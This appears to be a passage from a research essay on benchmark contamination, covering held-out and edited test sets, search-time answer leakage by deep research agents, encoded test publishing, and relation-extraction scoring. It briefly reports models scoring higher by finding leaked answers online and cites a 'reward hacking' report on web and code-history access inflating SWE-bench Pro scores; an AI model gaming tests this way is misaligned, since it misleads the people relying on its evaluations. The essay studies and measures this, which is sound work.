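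*MathArena* (2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, when the questions can't yet be in the training data. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than on the new 2025 one, which the study attributes to contamination. But the competition's difficulty varies from year to year, so some of the gap could come from an easier 2024 exam. Finding the gap in many models doesn't rule this out, because they all answered the same 60 questions.

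Differences in difficulty can also hide an exposure effect. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. The 28 models averaged 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the private ones. Either exposure had no effect or the public questions were hard enough to conceal it. *AusClinBench* states that the comparison is not a test of contamination.

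Matching the two sets more closely reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing public tasks with private ones of matched difficulty, and warns that a gap can remain even after the sets pass formal matching checks. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) matches public and private benchmarks only by subject, which leaves more room for differences in difficulty.

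Editing existing questions keeps their difficulty more constant. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, for example by requiring lower-case file names. When the *Benchleaking* study reran the comparison in November 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the edited ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13 and 16 points suggest that the models had adapted to the original versions, though some edits may also have made the tasks harder.

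DeepSWE was a new test months earlier. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and zero on DeepSWE, and suggested that contamination of older tests might partly explain the gap. However, the best model scored only 70% on DeepSWE, so the test may just be much harder.

### Answers found during the test

Some models can now search the web during a test, so they can find answers that were never in their training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that definitions based on overlap between training and test data don't cover this case.

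Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied search-time contamination in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an open model from Alibaba that searches and reads web pages before answering. They flagged a question if the model's search results included pages that host benchmarks or exam questions. They compared the score on all questions with the score on unflagged ones, and reported that search-time contamination can raise scores by up to 4%. The third column of the table shows how often the model opened a page that contained both the question and its answer.

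| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Score, all questions | Score, questions not suspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 87.3 | 90.2 | −2.9 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 91.3 | 92.8 | −1.5 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 94.9 | 94.2 | +0.6 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 76.2 | 74.4 | +1.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 40.6 | 37.6 | +3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, selected questions | 149 | 2.0% | 24.8 | 20.8 | +4.1 |

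Wang and colleagues assume that the suspect questions are as hard as the others, but judging by the table, they don't seem to be. The difference is negative on MedMCQA, where the model found the most answers, probably because it searched more when a question was difficult. The 4-point result comes from the smallest benchmark, where the model found only three answers online, so finding them added at most 2 points.

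Finding leaked answers helped the model. On MedMCQA, it got about 95% of the questions right when it found the leaked answer, compared with 84% of the suspect questions for which it found neither the question text nor the answer. If it would have got 84% of the first group right without the leaks, the leaks added two to three points to its overall score.

Running the same questions with open and with restricted access keeps their difficulty constant. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro with open access to the web and the code's history, and 73.0% with restricted access. The restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate help.

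### Preventing exposure

Keeping the test private is the most obvious protection, and GSM1k was initially kept private for this reason. But testing commercial models on it still meant sending the questions to other companies' servers and trusting those companies not to train on them. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that private testing limits how often developers can run a test and makes it harder for others to check the results. Many companies also won't hand over their models for outside testing.

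New questions avoid these problems for a while. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe AntiLeakBench, which automatically builds questions from facts that became known after a model's training data ended. Such questions stop being new once a later model trains on them, and replacing them makes it hard to compare scores from year to year. Public benchmarks also become less reliable over time. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had helped create, "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

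Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish tests only in encoded form. They define a contamination-resistant dataset as a transformed version φ(D) of a plain-text dataset D that meets two conditions for a model M:

- Inference utility: M(φ(D)) gives valid performance on the task.
- Unlearnability: for a loss function L and model parameters θ, training steps on φ(D), ∇θL(Mθ, φ(D)), fail to improve the model's generalised performance.

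They also require that recovering D from φ(D) be impractical, that the model answer the transformed questions much as it would answer the originals, and that other models be able to use the dataset.

The second condition seems too weak. Contamination is harmful because it raises the score on the test items even when the model gets no better at anything else. Plain copies of the MATH test raised the scores of Schaeffer and colleagues' models but didn't help them on reworded problems, so those copies came close to meeting the condition. A better definition would require that training on φ(D) doesn't raise the model's score on D.

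Training a transformer, the standard type of language model, on a text requires all of the words, but continuing a text it has already read requires only some stored numbers. These are a cache of "keys" and "values" from each layer and the state of the last word before the final layer. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing these numbers for each question, along with the answers in plain text. A test encoded for one model would have to be translated for others, which works best between similar designs.

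The scheme has other drawbacks. Attackers can reconstruct the text from the caches of some models, mainly older designs. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 GB, or about 350 MB if heavily compressed. People can't read the questions to check them for mistakes, and the scheme doesn't suit conversations or tasks in which the model's actions change what it sees next. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate storage needs but don't report a trial of the full scheme.

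### Applying these methods to relation extraction

Ign F1 corrects only for facts in the labelled training documents, not for facts a model learned in pre-training. The methods above differ in which of these two kinds of exposure they could measure.

Singh's paired design would suit the labelled documents. Researchers could randomly split the facts that DocRED's training and development sets share into two halves. They would train one system without the documents that support the first half and another without those that support the second, and compare their recall on the same development facts. They would have to remove whole documents, because deleting only a label would teach the system that the two entities are unrelated. The development set has at most about 1,100 shared facts. If the two systems disagreed on a fifth of them, the comparison could detect a difference in recall of about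 three points. This would show whether seen facts inflate F1. The gap between F1 and Ign F1 can't show this, because a gap appears even without memorisation.

The paired design would miss what a language model learned in pre-training, because both copies would start with the same knowledge. DocRED's documents come from Wikipedia, which is in most language models' training data, and the most common facts also appear in many other texts. Spiking can't correct for this afterwards, because it needs some items that the model was never trained on, and every model trained on web text has been exposed to facts like (Stockholm, country, Sweden). Spiking's memorisation signal also measures how familiar the wording is. The signal could therefore be weak for a newly written article about a fact the model had learned well, in which case the formula would leave the score almost unchanged.

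A developer could avoid this problem by adding articles about invented institutions to the pre-training data and leaving out similar ones. Testing the model on new documents that mention both groups would show how much more often it extracts the facts it was trained on. This would measure the effect of learning a fact from ordinary text, the kind of exposure that matters most for language models, but only developers who train their own models could do it.

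An Anti-Hack score would be easy to add to DocRED's scoring program, but too severe. In the earlier example of 90 predictions, 27 of the 60 correct ones were seen facts. Counting these as wrong while leaving the totals unchanged gives a precision of 33/90, a recall of 33/100 and an F1 of 0.347, compared with 0.559 for Ign F1. Even a system that read every document perfectly would lose credit for every seen fact. Encoding the test documents wouldn't help either, because it would hide the articles but not the facts in them.

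Outsiders can still write a second version of the test. Meng and colleagues replaced the names in DocRED's documents, an approach similar to MaxxBench's edits, but part of the resulting drop in scores comes from the new names being less familiar.

New articles about recent events would keep the names natural, as AntiLeakBench does for questions, but they would still mention many old facts. Annotators would also have to label them as completely as the old articles. ATLOP scores 16 points higher with Re-DocRED's more complete labels, so a difference in labelling could easily change scores more than exposure does.
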